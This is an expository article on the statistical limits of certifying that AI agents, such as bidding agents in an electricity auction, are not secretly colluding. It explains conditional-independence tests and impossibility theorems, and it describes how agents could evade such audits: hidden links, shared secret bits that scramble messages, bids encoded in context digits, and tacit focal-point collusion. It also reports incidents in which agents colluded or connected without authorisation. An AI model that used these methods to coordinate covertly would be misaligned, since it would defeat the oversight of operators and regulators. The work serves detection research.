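# Fundamental limits on certifying that AI agents are not secretly coordinating

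## What a certificate of no coordination would claim

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, or some other learning system, chooses its own next steps and acts on them with little supervision. Companies are starting to let such agents make decisions, and researchers already have them bidding, setting prices and negotiating in experiments. Competition authorities have long asked whether rival firms decide separately. In public procurement, one safeguard is the Certificate of Independent Bid Determination, in which a firm attests that it has not consulted its competitors. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that the certificate makes prosecution easier, because a firm that signs and colludes has also lied under oath, but does not physically stop anyone from talking.

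A firm that runs an agent is in a worse position to sign such a certificate, because its managers may have consulted nobody and still not know what the agent did. Someone else then has to judge from the agents' behaviour, and it is not obvious what that person could honestly certify.

Suppose an electricity grid operator buys reserve power every day by sealed bid. Firms A and B are the only suppliers, and each lets an AI agent set its price. For simplicity, each agent can bid only high or low. The operator pays the high price only if both agents bid high. It hires an auditor and asks for a certificate that the agents do not coordinate. The auditor has the record of all past bids and everything that both agents may legitimately know on a given day, such as the demand forecast, the price of gas and the auction rules. This shared information is the context, written Z. The bids of agents A and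 B are X and Y.

The case is invented, but its parts exist. In the office marketplace of Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no person intervened once trading had begun. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning agents in simulated markets kept prices above competitive levels without any instruction to collude, particularly when network limits were binding. The paper presents this as a warning rather than a conclusive result. In practice, few firms may be deliberately connecting agents to one another yet, judging by those in several industries that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Agents can also connect on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working independently found one another through shared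 infrastructure, which Anderson discusses in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026).

### Coordination and innocent similarity

Two agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another. They can do this in at least three ways, which leave different traces.

The most familiar way to coordinate is through live messages. For example, each morning agent A tells agent B that it will bid high, and B does the same. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. An auditor who could read that channel would easily have found the agreement. But the messages may travel by a hidden link, meaning any route that carries one agent's private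 information to another without the auditor seeing it. They may also be hidden in text that looks harmless. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "secret collusion" for collusion through such disguised messages.

Agents can also coordinate through shared secret randomness, without exchanging messages during the auctions. Before the first auction, both agents receive the same list of coin flips. On a day marked heads both bid high, and on a day marked tails both bid low. A wiretap on every line between the firms would pick up nothing if it started on the first day of bidding. The coin flips help the firms because always bidding high would attract attention, whereas bidding high on an irregular half of days looks like a normal market. Motwani and colleagues discuss a list of this sort, the one-time pad, as an ingredient for hiding messages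 so well that no statistical analysis can find them, but the agents in the auction have no messages to hide.

The third way is a rule agreed beforehand: both agents bid high whenever the demand forecast passes some threshold. Each can apply it alone, from public data. But Motwani and colleagues note that agents can also settle on the same convention without talking if one option, which game theorists call a focal point, stands out to all of them. In the pricing game, when Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured a similar effect among language-model pricing agents. Two patient agents, which give weight to future profits, raised prices by 22 percent, while five raised them by only 3 percent. Economists call this tacit collusion. Whether it amounts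 to an agreement is partly a legal question, and a statistical audit will not settle it.

Reading the agents' messages does little to detect the second and third kinds. Even agents that do talk to each other may not mention the coordination. In one environment studied in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), collusion arose without instruction, and the agents put it into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

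Certifiers have to distinguish all of this from innocent similarity. Both agents might bid high because expensive gas has raised both firms' costs, or because both firms bought the same underlying model, which tends to give the same answer to the same question. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a shared software project gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents didn't need to conspire to do this. If each agent independently picks the name with probability 0.6, any two of them will both pick it 36 percent of the time. Reid and colleagues make the same point about errors, noting that a flaw in one specification recurs in every copy of the agent.

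These cases differ in how agent B would respond to a change in agent A. If the two exchange messages, changing A's private information changes B's bid. If they share a secret list, giving A a new list ends the matching. If they follow an agreed rule, B bids high because it expects A to do the same, and it would have reason to stop if A followed a different policy. If B is innocent and simply sees the same gas price as A, its bid would stay the same whatever was going on inside A. The auditor in the example has only a table of past bids and cannot make any of these changes.

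### Conditional independence

The auditor can try to establish a property of the bids from such a table. Regulators of human firms are in a similar position. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* observes that nobody can verify how executives arrive at coordinated prices, so enforcement against tacit collusion is based on conduct.

The usual property is conditional independence. It holds when, for every pair of bids x and y and every context z,

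P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z) × P(Y = y | Z = z).

The left side is the probability of seeing both bids in that context, and the right side is the product of their separate probabilities in the same context. The equation means that once the auditor knows the context, learning A's bid does not improve a prediction of B's.

In one hypothetical context, a cold weekday with expensive gas, agent A bids high 60 percent of the time and agent B 50 percent. In each inner cell below, the first number is the probability under independence, and the second is the probability under one possible form of coordination.

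| | B bids high | B bids low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bids high | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A bids low | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The totals are the same in both versions and only the combinations differ, so neither firm's record looks odd by itself. When the firms bid independently, B bids high half the time whether or not A does. In the coordinated version, B bids high on two-thirds (0.40/0.60) of the days when A bids high.

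The comparison needs to stay within one context. Suppose two honest agents each bid high with probability 0.9 when gas is expensive and 0.1 when it is cheap, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the agents' bids are independent within each kind of day. An auditor who ignored the gas price and pooled all the days would see each agent bidding high half the time and would expect both to bid high on 25 percent of days, but they would actually do so on 41 percent. By the measure introduced below, these honest agents would look more dependent than the coordinating pair in the table.

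Conditional independence therefore subtracts the similarity that the context explains, but not similarity caused by something the auditor left out of it. It also misses some kinds of coordination, since two agents can follow an agreed rule on public data and still satisfy the equation.

### Accusing and certifying

The usual measure of how far a pair of agents is from independence is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. The distance between the two versions of the table is 0.2, and the event that differs by this much is "the two bids match", which has probability 0.5 under independence and 0.7 under coordination. If both versions are equally likely at the start, an auditor who sees one day's pair of bids can correctly guess which version produced them at most 60 percent of the time.

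More days help. A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the data into a decision to accuse or not to accuse. Suppose the auditor has 100 days in the same context, that the days do not influence one another, and that the auditor somehow knows B bids high half the time. Independent bids then match on about 50 days, whatever A's habits are. The auditor decides to accuse if the bids match on 60 days or more, or on 40 or fewer. (The lower limit is there because firms can also collude by taking turns.)

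A test's level is the highest rate at which it flags agents that are conditionally independent. Here it is 5.7 percent, from chance alone. The test's power is the rate at which it flags agents that are dependent, which is about 99 percent for the coordinated version of the table.

The word "highest" in the definition of level matters because, as Rose and colleagues explain, when many distributions count as innocent, a test has to keep its rate of false accusations below the stated level for every one of them. If the auditor did not know B's habits, the innocent cases would include two agents that each independently bid high nine days in ten. Their bids would match 82 percent of the time, and the rule above would almost always accuse them. A better test would first estimate each agent's habits from the data, but it would still have to meet the same guarantee for every innocent pair.

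Now suppose the auditor has only 10 days, and accuses if the bids match on at least nine days or at most one. The test has an excellent level, about 2 percent, but its power against the coordinated pair is only 15 percent, so it misses that pair 85 times in 100. An operator who takes the lack of an accusation to mean the agents are not coordinating will usually be wrong about agents that are. An auditor who ignored the data and accused 5 percent of all pairs at random would do even worse, with a level of 5 percent and a power of 5 percent. An impossibility theorem shows that no test with a guaranteed level of 5 percent has more power than this when the context varies continuously and the auditor assumes nothing further.

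Unlike an accusation, a certificate asserts that dependence is absent, or smaller than some stated size epsilon. A false accusation against honest agents harms the firms. If the auditor instead issues a false certificate, clearing agents whose dependence exceeds epsilon, the operator keeps paying the high price and probably stops looking. A low level protects only the firms, because it limits only false accusations. The operator needs a low false-certificate rate, defined as the highest rate at which the procedure certifies agents whose dependence exceeds epsilon.

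With 100 days of bids, the auditor can keep both errors low. Suppose epsilon is 0.2, with distance measured from the independent table with the same totals, and the auditor certifies a pair when its bids match on 41 to 59 days. The auditor then certifies honest pairs 94 percent of the time, and pairs at a distance of 0.2 or more at most 1.3 percent of the time. With 10 days, the auditor can't keep both errors low. Even certifying only on exactly five matches would reject three in four honest pairs and still certify the coordinated pair about one time in ten. For a record that short, it is often sensible to report that the data are inconclusive, an option missing from a simple choice between accusing and not accusing.

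Epsilon cannot be zero. If a pair's bids match on 50.1 percent of days instead of 50, the 100-day procedure certifies that pair almost exactly as often as it certifies an honest one, and no choice of limits would change that much. It still certifies a pair at a distance of 0.05 about four times in five. The strongest claim the auditor could sign in this example is therefore roughly that, in this context, if the days are independent of one another and B bids high half the time, the dependence between the two agents' bids is below 0.2, according to a procedure that wrongly certifies a pair with dependence of 0.2 or more at most 1.3 percent of the time.

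## What conditional independence does and does not say about coordination

The measured dependence between agents varies with what the auditor includes in the context, Z. The same record of bids can show strong dependence under one choice of Z and none under another. Choosing Z is partly a judgement about what competitors may legitimately share, so the auditor cannot choose it from the data alone.

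### Leaving a shared input out

The idea that a shared input can explain a correlation goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) says roughly that if two events happen together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. Holding that common cause fixed makes the correlation disappear. In Reichenbach's terms, the cause "screens off" one event from the other.

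Reichenbach's illustration is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose they get tainted food on 10 percent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Both are then ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with about 2.9 percent if the illnesses were independent. The tainted food screens off one illness from the other, just as the gas price did for the honest agents' bids in the earlier example.

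Even so, the pattern does not show what happened on any one night. When both actors are ill, there is about a one in eight chance that the food was fine. Similarly, an auditor who finds dependence over a year of bids can't tell on which days the agents coordinated.

Bidding agents usually share more than one input. Suppose the auditor records the price of gas but doesn't know that both firms buy the same commercial weather forecast. Each agent bids high with probability 0.9 when gas is expensive and the forecast is cold, 0.5 when only one of these is true, and 0.1 when neither is. The four combinations are equally common, and the agents randomise separately. If the auditor ignores both facts, the bids are at a distance of 0.16 from independence. Conditioning on the gas price alone halves this to 0.08, and conditioning on both facts brings it to zero. In an earlier version of the Stanford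 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, Arntzenius makes the same point with two unrelated commuters who both avoid full trains and both like dining cars. Their choices of train stay correlated until one knows both whether the train is full and whether it has a dining car. A coarse record of a single input has the same effect, so an auditor who writes down "expensive" or "cheap" instead of the actual gas price should expect some dependence between honest agents to remain.

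Similar trends over time can also mislead the auditor. Arntzenius discusses British bread prices and Venetian sea levels, which have both risen for centuries and so correlate, presumably with no common cause. Two agents whose bids both rise as they learn would look dependent for the same reason. Arntzenius's remedy is to condition on the earlier values of each series, which here means including past bids in Z.

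An accused firm can always reply that the auditor left out an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a mathematical result that one can in principle attribute any correlation to a hidden common cause by embedding the events in a larger probability space, so the auditor cannot refute this reply in general. The reply therefore deserves little weight until the firm names the missing input. The auditor can then record that input, condition on it, and check whether the dependence disappears.

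But removing the dependence isn't enough to clear the firm. The secret list of coin flips is also a common cause of the two bids, and conditioning on it makes them independent. If the auditor obtained the list and added it to Z, the colluding agents would pass. Mathematically, the list and the weather forecast play the same role. The only difference is that the auditor considers the forecast legitimate.

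### Adding the transcript

If an auditor adds the agents' logged messages to Z because both agents have seen them, agents that coordinate openly through those messages can pass the test.

Suppose agent A has a private cost U each day, which is high or low with equal probability. Agent A sends U to agent B, and both agents bid high if U is high and low if it is low. Given only the ordinary context, each agent bids high half the time and the two bids always match. The distance from independence is 0.5, the largest possible for two agents that each choose between two actions. If the auditor also conditions on the message, the bids become independent. When the message is "high", each agent bids high with probability 1, and both bid high with probability 1 × 1 = 1. When it is "low", these probabilities are all 0, so the equation for conditional independence holds exactly in both cases.

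This is not special to one-bit messages. Communication complexity, the field that studies how much two parties must say to each other to compute something together, calls the general fact the rectangle property. Let A hold a private input U and B a private input V, independent of each other given the context, and let each agent have its own private random numbers. The agents then exchange messages, producing a transcript T. The short proof given by Li (2018), in *Trading information complexity for error II*, goes through the conversation one message at a time. When it is A's turn, the probability of each possible message depends on U and on what the agents have already said, but not on V. When it is B's turn, it depends on V and not on U. Multiplying these probabilities along the whole conversation, and collecting A's factors in one place and B's in another, gives

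P(T = t | U = u, V = v, Z = z) = a(u) × b(v),

where the functions a and b depend on the transcript and the context. The name comes from a picture of the same fact. *Asymptotically Optimal Lower Bounds on the NIH-Multi-Party Information* (2009) treats each party's random numbers as a second input. The inputs that produce a given transcript then form a rectangle, in the sense that any of A's inputs that fit the transcript can occur with any of B's that fit it.

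Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about what the auditor knows after reading the transcript:

P(U = u, V = v | T = t, Z = z) = [P(U = u | Z = z) × a(u)] × [P(V = v | Z = z) × b(v)] / P(T = t | Z = z).

One bracket contains only A's input and the other only B's, so if the inputs were independent before the conversation, they are still independent given the transcript. Each agent then acts on its own input, its own random numbers and the transcript, so their actions are also independent given the transcript. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the parties' outputs. The same reasoning applies to more than two agents, since *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2011) derives the same factorisation for any number of parties, with one factor for each.

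This result holds because each message has a single author and the auditor conditions on all of the messages. Conditioning on something that two agents jointly cause usually creates dependence between them, and conditioning on a summary of the conversation can do the same. In Li's example of a simple protocol, Alice sends Bob her bit and Bob replies with his, so both learn whether the bits differ. Suppose the bits are independent coin flips and each party later acts only on its own bit. Given both messages, the bits are fixed, so no dependence remains. But if the log records only that the bits matched, each bit determines the other, and the distance from independence rises from 0 to 0.5. An auditor who keeps only condensed logs can therefore mistake honest agents for ones that are secretly coordinating.

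The auditor can also infer from the factorisation that if dependence remains after the full transcript has been included in Z, the logged messages cannot account for it and some assumption must have failed. Perhaps the log is incomplete, or the agents had related inputs or shared random numbers from the start. The conversation will not generally remove a relation that was already there, because the transcript only rescales the original distribution of inputs by a product with one factor per party, a property stated in *Strong XOR Lemma for Communication with Bounded Rounds* (2022).

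It therefore makes sense to run the analysis with and without the transcript. If dependence disappears when the auditor adds the transcript, that suggests the messages account for it, and someone should read them, though reading them can reveal only so much. The auditor cannot tell from the statistics who informed whom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three causal structures produce the same pattern of independence. In the auction, these are A informing B, B informing A, and an outside announcement reaching both.

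Past bids can also serve as a transcript. If the grid operator publishes the bids after each auction, each entry in the public record has one author, just like a message, and two agents can collude tacitly through this record alone. For example, each agent might usually bid high, but make low bids more likely for a week whenever the other has undercut it. If they randomise separately, their bids on any given day are independent given the record, so they pass. Leaving past bids out of Z would let the auditor see this dependence, but would also bring back the false alarms from agents whose bids merely drift upward together.

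### Sharing a secret

The agents' position changes if they share even one bit that the auditor doesn't have. Before the auction, A and B both receive the result K of a fair coin flip. Agent A again has a private cost U, but now sends U if K is 0 and the opposite of U if K is 1. The four possible cases are equally likely, and 1 stands for "high".

| Secret K | A's cost U | Message | A's bid | B's bid |
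|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who sees the message 0 learns nothing about A's cost, which is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent B has K, so it can unscramble the message and copy A's bid. Given the message, the bids still match every time, and each is high half the time. The distance from independence is 0.5, the same as if the auditor had not read the message.

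The factorisation does not apply to this auditor because both agents' inputs include K and so are not independent. Suruga fixes the value of any shared randomness before factorising the transcript, but an auditor who does not know K cannot do this. An auditor who knew K could add it to Z along with the message, and the pair would pass again.

The example also shows why it is risky to infer a lack of influence from a lack of correlation. A's cost helps to determine the message, yet the two are statistically independent. Inferences from independence to causal structure commonly rely on an assumption called faithfulness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the condition that the only independencies present are those the causal structure entails. This assumption may be reasonable for barometers and storms, but it is a poor one for agents that can choose their own code, since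 a good code creates an independence that the causal structure does not entail.

Still, testing conditional independence helps in this case. The message looks like noise, but an auditor with enough days of data can detect the coordination from the agents' actions.

### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

Agents that coordinate by applying a shared rule to public data leave no such trace. Under the demand-forecast rule described earlier, X = f(Z) and Y = f(Z) for the same function f. Once the auditor fixes the full context, each bid is certain and the equation again becomes 1 = 1 × 1.

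A more general version of the argument needs only the basic rules of conditional independence. In *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (1979), Philip Dawid proposed these rules as a framework for much of statistical inference, and he listed five of them in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014). By one rule, any variable Y is independent of Z given Z, because once Z is known, Y can add no information about it. By another, if Y is independent of Z, it is also independent of any function of Z. So Y is independent of f(Z) given Z. The argument assumes nothing about Y, so if the context fully determines an agent's action, that action is independent of every other variable given the context, including the actions of agents it is colluding with.

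Two copies of one model can produce the same data as the conspirators without any agreement. If each copy maps the context to a bid in the same fixed way, then again X = f(Z) and Y = f(Z). The joint distribution of bids and contexts is identical for both pairs, so no statistic computed from the table, whether or not it measures conditional independence, could tell them apart, even with an unlimited number of days. Copies that add separate random noise also pass the conditional independence test. They would fail it if they happened to draw that noise from the same random seed, even though nobody had planned anything. How much dependence real copies show is an empirical question.

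To distinguish an agreement from a shared disposition, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as how B responds when the auditor changes A's policy. Changing A's policy is an intervention, and a table of past bids contains no interventions. Dawid distinguishes observing a system from intervening in it, and stresses that applying conclusions from one to the other requires further assumptions.

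When agents are honest, the auditor should make Z as detailed as possible, because detail removes dependence that comes from overlooked inputs. But detail can also hide coordination. Suppose the agents have agreed to bid high whenever the last digit of the gas price is even, and low otherwise. An auditor who records gas only as cheap or expensive would see bids that always match and are high about half the time, a distance of 0.5. An auditor who records the exact price would see no dependence.

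Conditioning on a more detailed context also requires more data. The usual set-up has a separate two-by-two table for each value of Z, which *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with a medical experiment. With ten yes-or-no facts in the context there are 1,024 tables, so three years of daily auctions would put about one day in each. A table with one day in it can't show whether two bids are correlated.

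### Choosing which days to audit

The auditor can also condition on something without meaning to, through the choice of which days enter the record. Take two honest agents whose bids are independent fair coin flips, with heads for high. Suppose the operator only keeps the record when at least one agent bids high, perhaps because a high bid triggers an alert. Three equally likely outcomes remain: both high, only A high, and only B high. Counting a high bid as 1 and a low bid as 0, each agent's average is now 2/3, and the average of the product of the two bids is 1/3. The covariance, which is zero for independent bids, is

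1/3 − (2/3 × 2/3) = −1/9.

If A bid low on a recorded day, B must have bid high, because days when both bid low are not recorded. The distance of the recorded bids from independence is 2/9, or about 0.22. A certificate with epsilon set at 0.2 would therefore have to exclude this pair, even though the agents have no connection to each other.

Selection can also hide coordination. In the cold-weekday example, the coordinating pair was at a distance of 0.2 from independence, and the honest pair with the same totals was at 0. If the auditor drops the days on which both agents bid low, the coordinating pair moves to about 0.08 and the honest pair to about 0.19, so the auditor would find the coordinating pair closer to independence than the honest one.

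Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like "this day entered the record", a collider. The auction price is also a collider, because the operator pays the high price only when both agents bid high. An auditor who looked only at low-price days would again find a covariance of −1/9 between the two honest coin-flippers. So Z should contain only things that were settled before the agents acted, such as today's gas price, and not today's auction price.

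The table below shows where dependence can appear for each arrangement. It assumes that the full context includes past bids if they are public, and that agents randomise separately unless they share a secret. If two arrangements have the same three entries, an auditor cannot tell them apart just by changing Z.

| Arrangement | Coarse summary of the context | Full context | Full context plus transcript |
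|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents with shared public inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Two copies of one model, no agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Rule on public data, agreed beforehand | Yes | No | No |
| Reacting to each other's published past bids | Yes | No | No |
| Open messages about private information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Messages through a hidden link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared secret, with or without a scrambled message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
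| Honest agents, with days selected by their bids | Yes | Yes | Yes |

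## Why no test works without assumptions

A hidden link leaves some dependence between two agents' bids even after the auditor conditions on the full context and the transcript. But that dependence is a property of the bids' probability distribution, and the auditor has only a finite record of days. How much the auditor can learn from that record depends largely on whether any context repeats.

### Shuffling the bids

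Suppose first that every day is alike, so there is no context to allow for. The auditor still doesn't know how often each agent tends to bid high, so counting matches alone could lead to false accusations. A permutation test solves this. The auditor keeps B's bids in order, shuffles A's bids among the days, and counts the matches for every possible shuffle. If the agents bid independently, A's actual order is no more likely than any other order of the same bids, so the actual number of matches will rank in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this guarantee holds for any number of days and any bidding habits.

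For example, suppose agents A and B each bid high on four of eight days, and their bids match every day. There are 70 ways to place A's four high bids, and only one matches B's bids on all eight days. Honest agents with these totals would match perfectly one time in 70, or 1.4 percent of the time, so the auditor can accuse them at the 5 percent level.

When the context varies, an honest agent A may bid high mostly on days with expensive gas, so the auditor can now shuffle its bids only among days with the same context. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this "local permutation test" also keeps its level without further assumptions, but its power depends on how often contexts repeat. Suppose five contexts occur twice each, and in each context both agents bid high on the same day and low on the other. Swapping or keeping A's two bids in each context gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and only the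 actual one makes the agents' bids match on all ten days. Honest agents would do this about 3 percent of the time, so the auditor can again accuse them.

If the ten days had ten different contexts, there would be nothing to shuffle, and the test would never flag anyone, however closely the bids matched. This always happens when the context is continuous, like a gas price measured to unlimited precision, because the chance of exactly the same value occurring twice is zero.

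### The theorem of Shah and Peters

One might hope that a cleverer test could do without repeats. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that none can. Suppose the context is continuous, and take any test that accuses each conditionally independent pair with probability at most alpha. The test then accuses each dependent pair with probability at most alpha too. In other words, for every dependent pair and every number of days n,

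power against that pair ≤ level of the test.

Such a test does no better than accusing agents at random. The theorem covers tests that combine the data with coin tosses, and it holds even if the auditor knows the range of possible prices and bids. Shah and Peters note that only Z must be continuous, not the agents' actions, so the theorem applies to an auction with just high and low bids.

The theorem allows a test to catch a particular colluding pair 99 percent of the time, but then there must be honest pairs that the test accuses 99 percent of the time, or as close to that as one likes. In practice, the test's usefulness depends on whether the auditor has good reason to rule those honest pairs out.

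Collecting more data does not remove the problem. Some tests guarantee that, for each honest pair, the rate of false accusations will settle at or below 5 percent as the record grows, a property called pointwise asymptotic level. The time this takes can vary without limit between pairs, so after any given number of days some honest pairs may still face a much higher rate. A stronger guarantee, uniform asymptotic level, is that the highest rate among all honest pairs will settle at or below 5 percent. Shah and Peters show that a test with this property has power of at most 5 percent in the long run against any dependent pair.

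Statisticians had long suspected something like this. Shah and Peters credit the conjecture to Arthur Gretton and mention earlier warnings in talks by Bernhard Schölkopf.

### Hiding a bid in the gas price

The proof starts from a colluding pair and changes its record very slightly, so that the same bids could have come from a conditionally independent pair.

Let bids and gas prices now be numbers between 0 and 1. On one day the gas price is Z = 0.7312, agent A bids X = 0.48, and agent B, which learns A's bid through a hidden link, bids something similar. Appending the digits of A's bid to the gas price gives Z' = 0.731248. This changes the price by less than 0.0001, but anyone who knows the new price can read A's bid from its fifth and sixth decimal places.

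If one does this every day, the context Z' determines A's bid, so the bids in the altered record are conditionally independent given Z', no matter how closely B's bids follow A's. Two agents with no link could produce the same record if both based their bids on the last digits of the gas price, as in the earlier example of the even last digit.

Shah and Peters carry out this construction in binary. They cut off the digits of Z far enough along to make the change as small as they like, then add noise so the result still has a continuous distribution. The noise is too small to prevent anyone from reading A's bid.

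Any test that flags the colluding pair more than 5 percent of the time corresponds to a region in the space of all possible records, and it flags every record inside that region. If the region consists of a finite number of boxes, a small enough change will rarely move a record across a boundary. The test will then flag the altered pair almost as often as the original, and still more than 5 percent of the time. But the altered pair is conditionally independent, so the test does not have a level of 5 percent.

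An auditor who knows this trick might design a stranger region, for example by checking whether the fifth and sixth digits of the gas price match A's bid. But there are many ways to write the bid into the price. One could replace each two-digit bid with another two-digit number from a code table, and there are 100 factorial such tables, a number with 158 digits. Shah and Peters construct a similarly large family of encodings that overlap very little. They approximate the test's region by boxes, which leaves an error region of very small volume. Because the encodings overlap so little, this small region cannot contain much of the probability of every encoding, so at least one encoding, which can depend on the test, defeats it.

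Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, give a second proof, which hides both agents' bids in the context. They divide the ranges of the bids, X and Y, and the gas price, Z, into m equal intervals each. They then divide each Z interval into m × m equal pieces, one for each combination of an X interval and a Y interval. For each day, they move Z to the piece of its interval that matches that day's bids, then redraw each bid independently at random within its own interval. The new bids are conditionally independent given the new Z, because Z determines their intervals and their positions within those intervals are independent. With m = 100 and prices between 0 and 1, each piece of the gas price is one millionth wide, and no number moves by more than 0.01.

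For the auction with high and low bids, it is enough to divide each interval into four pieces. If the gas price is in the first quarter of an interval, both agents bid high. In the second quarter only A does, in the third only B does, and in the fourth neither does. Neykov and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem for such discrete actions. If a valid and powerful test existed for discrete bids, one could use it on continuous bids by first sorting them into categories, which would contradict the theorem for continuous bids.

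In both proofs, the honest pair responds to minute changes in the context. Neykov and colleagues describe its behaviour as "wildly discontinuous" in Z. An auditor may doubt that a real bidding agent would act like this, and excluding such agents makes testing possible. But excluding them is an assumption, and if the context is continuous, no test of the bids can confirm it without a further assumption.

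### Far from independence and still untestable

Shah and Peters trace impossibility results of this kind back to Bahadur and Savage, who showed in 1956 that, without further assumptions, no useful test exists for whether a distribution has a mean of zero. This is because every distribution with a nonzero mean is nearly identical to one with a mean of zero. For example, if a distribution has a mean of 1, adding a one-in-a-million chance of a value near minus one million brings the mean to about zero, but an auditor with 100 observations would almost certainly see no difference.

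Conditional independence is different, because some dependent pairs are not close to any conditionally independent distribution. In Shah and Peters' example, the two actions are uniformly random numbers between −1 and 1, except that they always have the same sign, which is positive or negative with equal probability. The context Z is also uniformly random and is independent of the actions. Shah and Peters prove that the total variation distance between this distribution, Q, and any conditionally independent distribution P is at least 1/24.

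Their argument is short. If P and Q are at a distance delta, and some quantity always lies between −c and c, its average under P and its average under Q can differ by at most 2c × delta. Let f(Z) and g(Z) be the averages of X and Y given Z under P, and consider the product

(X − f(Z)) × (Y − g(Z)).

Under P, the average of this product is zero because X and Y are conditionally independent. Under Q, both actions average zero whatever Z is, and the average of XY is 1/4, so the average of the product is 1/4 plus the Q-average of f(Z)g(Z). The Q-average of f(Z)g(Z) is within 2 × delta of its P-average, which equals the P-average of XY. That is within 2 × delta of 1/4, so the average of the product under Q is at least 1/2 − 4 × delta. The product always lies between −4 and 4, so its averages under P and Q differ by at most 8 × delta. Therefore 1/2 − 4 × delta ≤ 8 × delta, so delta ≥ 1/24.

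The figure of 1/24 is conservative, since a direct calculation using only the signs of the two actions gives a distance of at least 1/3. The theorem still applies to this pair, so no valid test has power above its level against it.

The two proofs above are compatible with this gap because they use a different notion of closeness. Total variation distance compares the probabilities of events, even contrived ones such as "the fifth and sixth digits of the gas price encode A's bid". Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Neykov and colleagues show that every distribution with a density on a bounded range has conditionally independent distributions arbitrarily close to it in Wasserstein distance. They add that this only suggests testing is hard, since a test could respond to tiny movements. To prove it, they too need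 a large family of encodings.

The family matters because the auditor does not know which honest pair might be bidding. Suppose the auditor sees 100 days of bids from an honest pair picked at random from a large collection. A valid test flags each pair in the collection at most 5 percent of the time, so it also flags the randomly chosen pair at most 5 percent of the time. The test therefore cannot reliably detect a colluding pair whose records resemble those of the whole collection averaged together, even if no single honest pair resembles the colluding pair.

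### Why repeated contexts matter

In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2022) used this averaging to give a much shorter proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that readers can follow with a deck of cards.

We can let any colluding pair bid for a million days, each with a different context, and write each day's context and two bids on a card. A new pair of agents then bids from this deck. Each day someone draws a card at random, announces the context, has the agents make the two bids on the card, and puts the card back. Because no two cards have the same context, the context determines both bids. The new pair is therefore conditionally independent, and a valid test accuses it at most 5 percent of the time.

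In 100 days, the probability of drawing some card twice is at most

(100 × 99) / (2 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.005.

If no card comes up twice, the 100 cards are 100 ordinary days of the colluding pair. The test therefore flags the colluding pair at most 5.5 percent of the time. A deck of a billion cards would reduce the excess over 5 percent from 0.5 to 0.0005 percentage points. Since the deck can be arbitrarily large, the test's power cannot exceed 5 percent.

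The deck amounts to a rule book that lists both agents' bids for every context, whether or not the agents agreed on it beforehand. If no context repeats, an auditor cannot distinguish two agents following such a rule book from two agents with a live hidden link.

This proof is slightly weaker than Shah and Peters' original. A deck of cards is a discrete distribution, so the proof applies only to tests that keep their level for both discrete and continuous contexts, while theirs requires this only for continuous ones. But it shows that the difficulty doesn't come from continuity. Kim and colleagues bound the power of a test using the probability that contexts repeat, whether or not Z is continuous.

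Angelopoulos and colleagues set a sharper result for finitely many contexts as an exercise. The deck now has one card for each possible context, with a pair of bids drawn from the colluding pair's behaviour in that context. By the same reasoning, a test with level alpha has power at most alpha plus the probability that some context occurs twice in n days. For N equally likely contexts, this probability is at most n(n − 1)/(2N). The test's power can therefore barely exceed alpha when N is much larger than n squared. The original argument by Kim and colleagues establishes this only when N is much larger than n to the fourth power. For 100 days, the original argument requires far more than 100 million contexts, while the sharper result requires far more than 10,000.

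A bidding agent's context can easily have more than a million possible values. Twenty yes-or-no facts are enough, and so is a record of whether each of two agents bid high or low on each of the previous ten days. An auditor can include past bids in Z to avoid false alarms from drifting prices, but this makes repeated values of Z much rarer.

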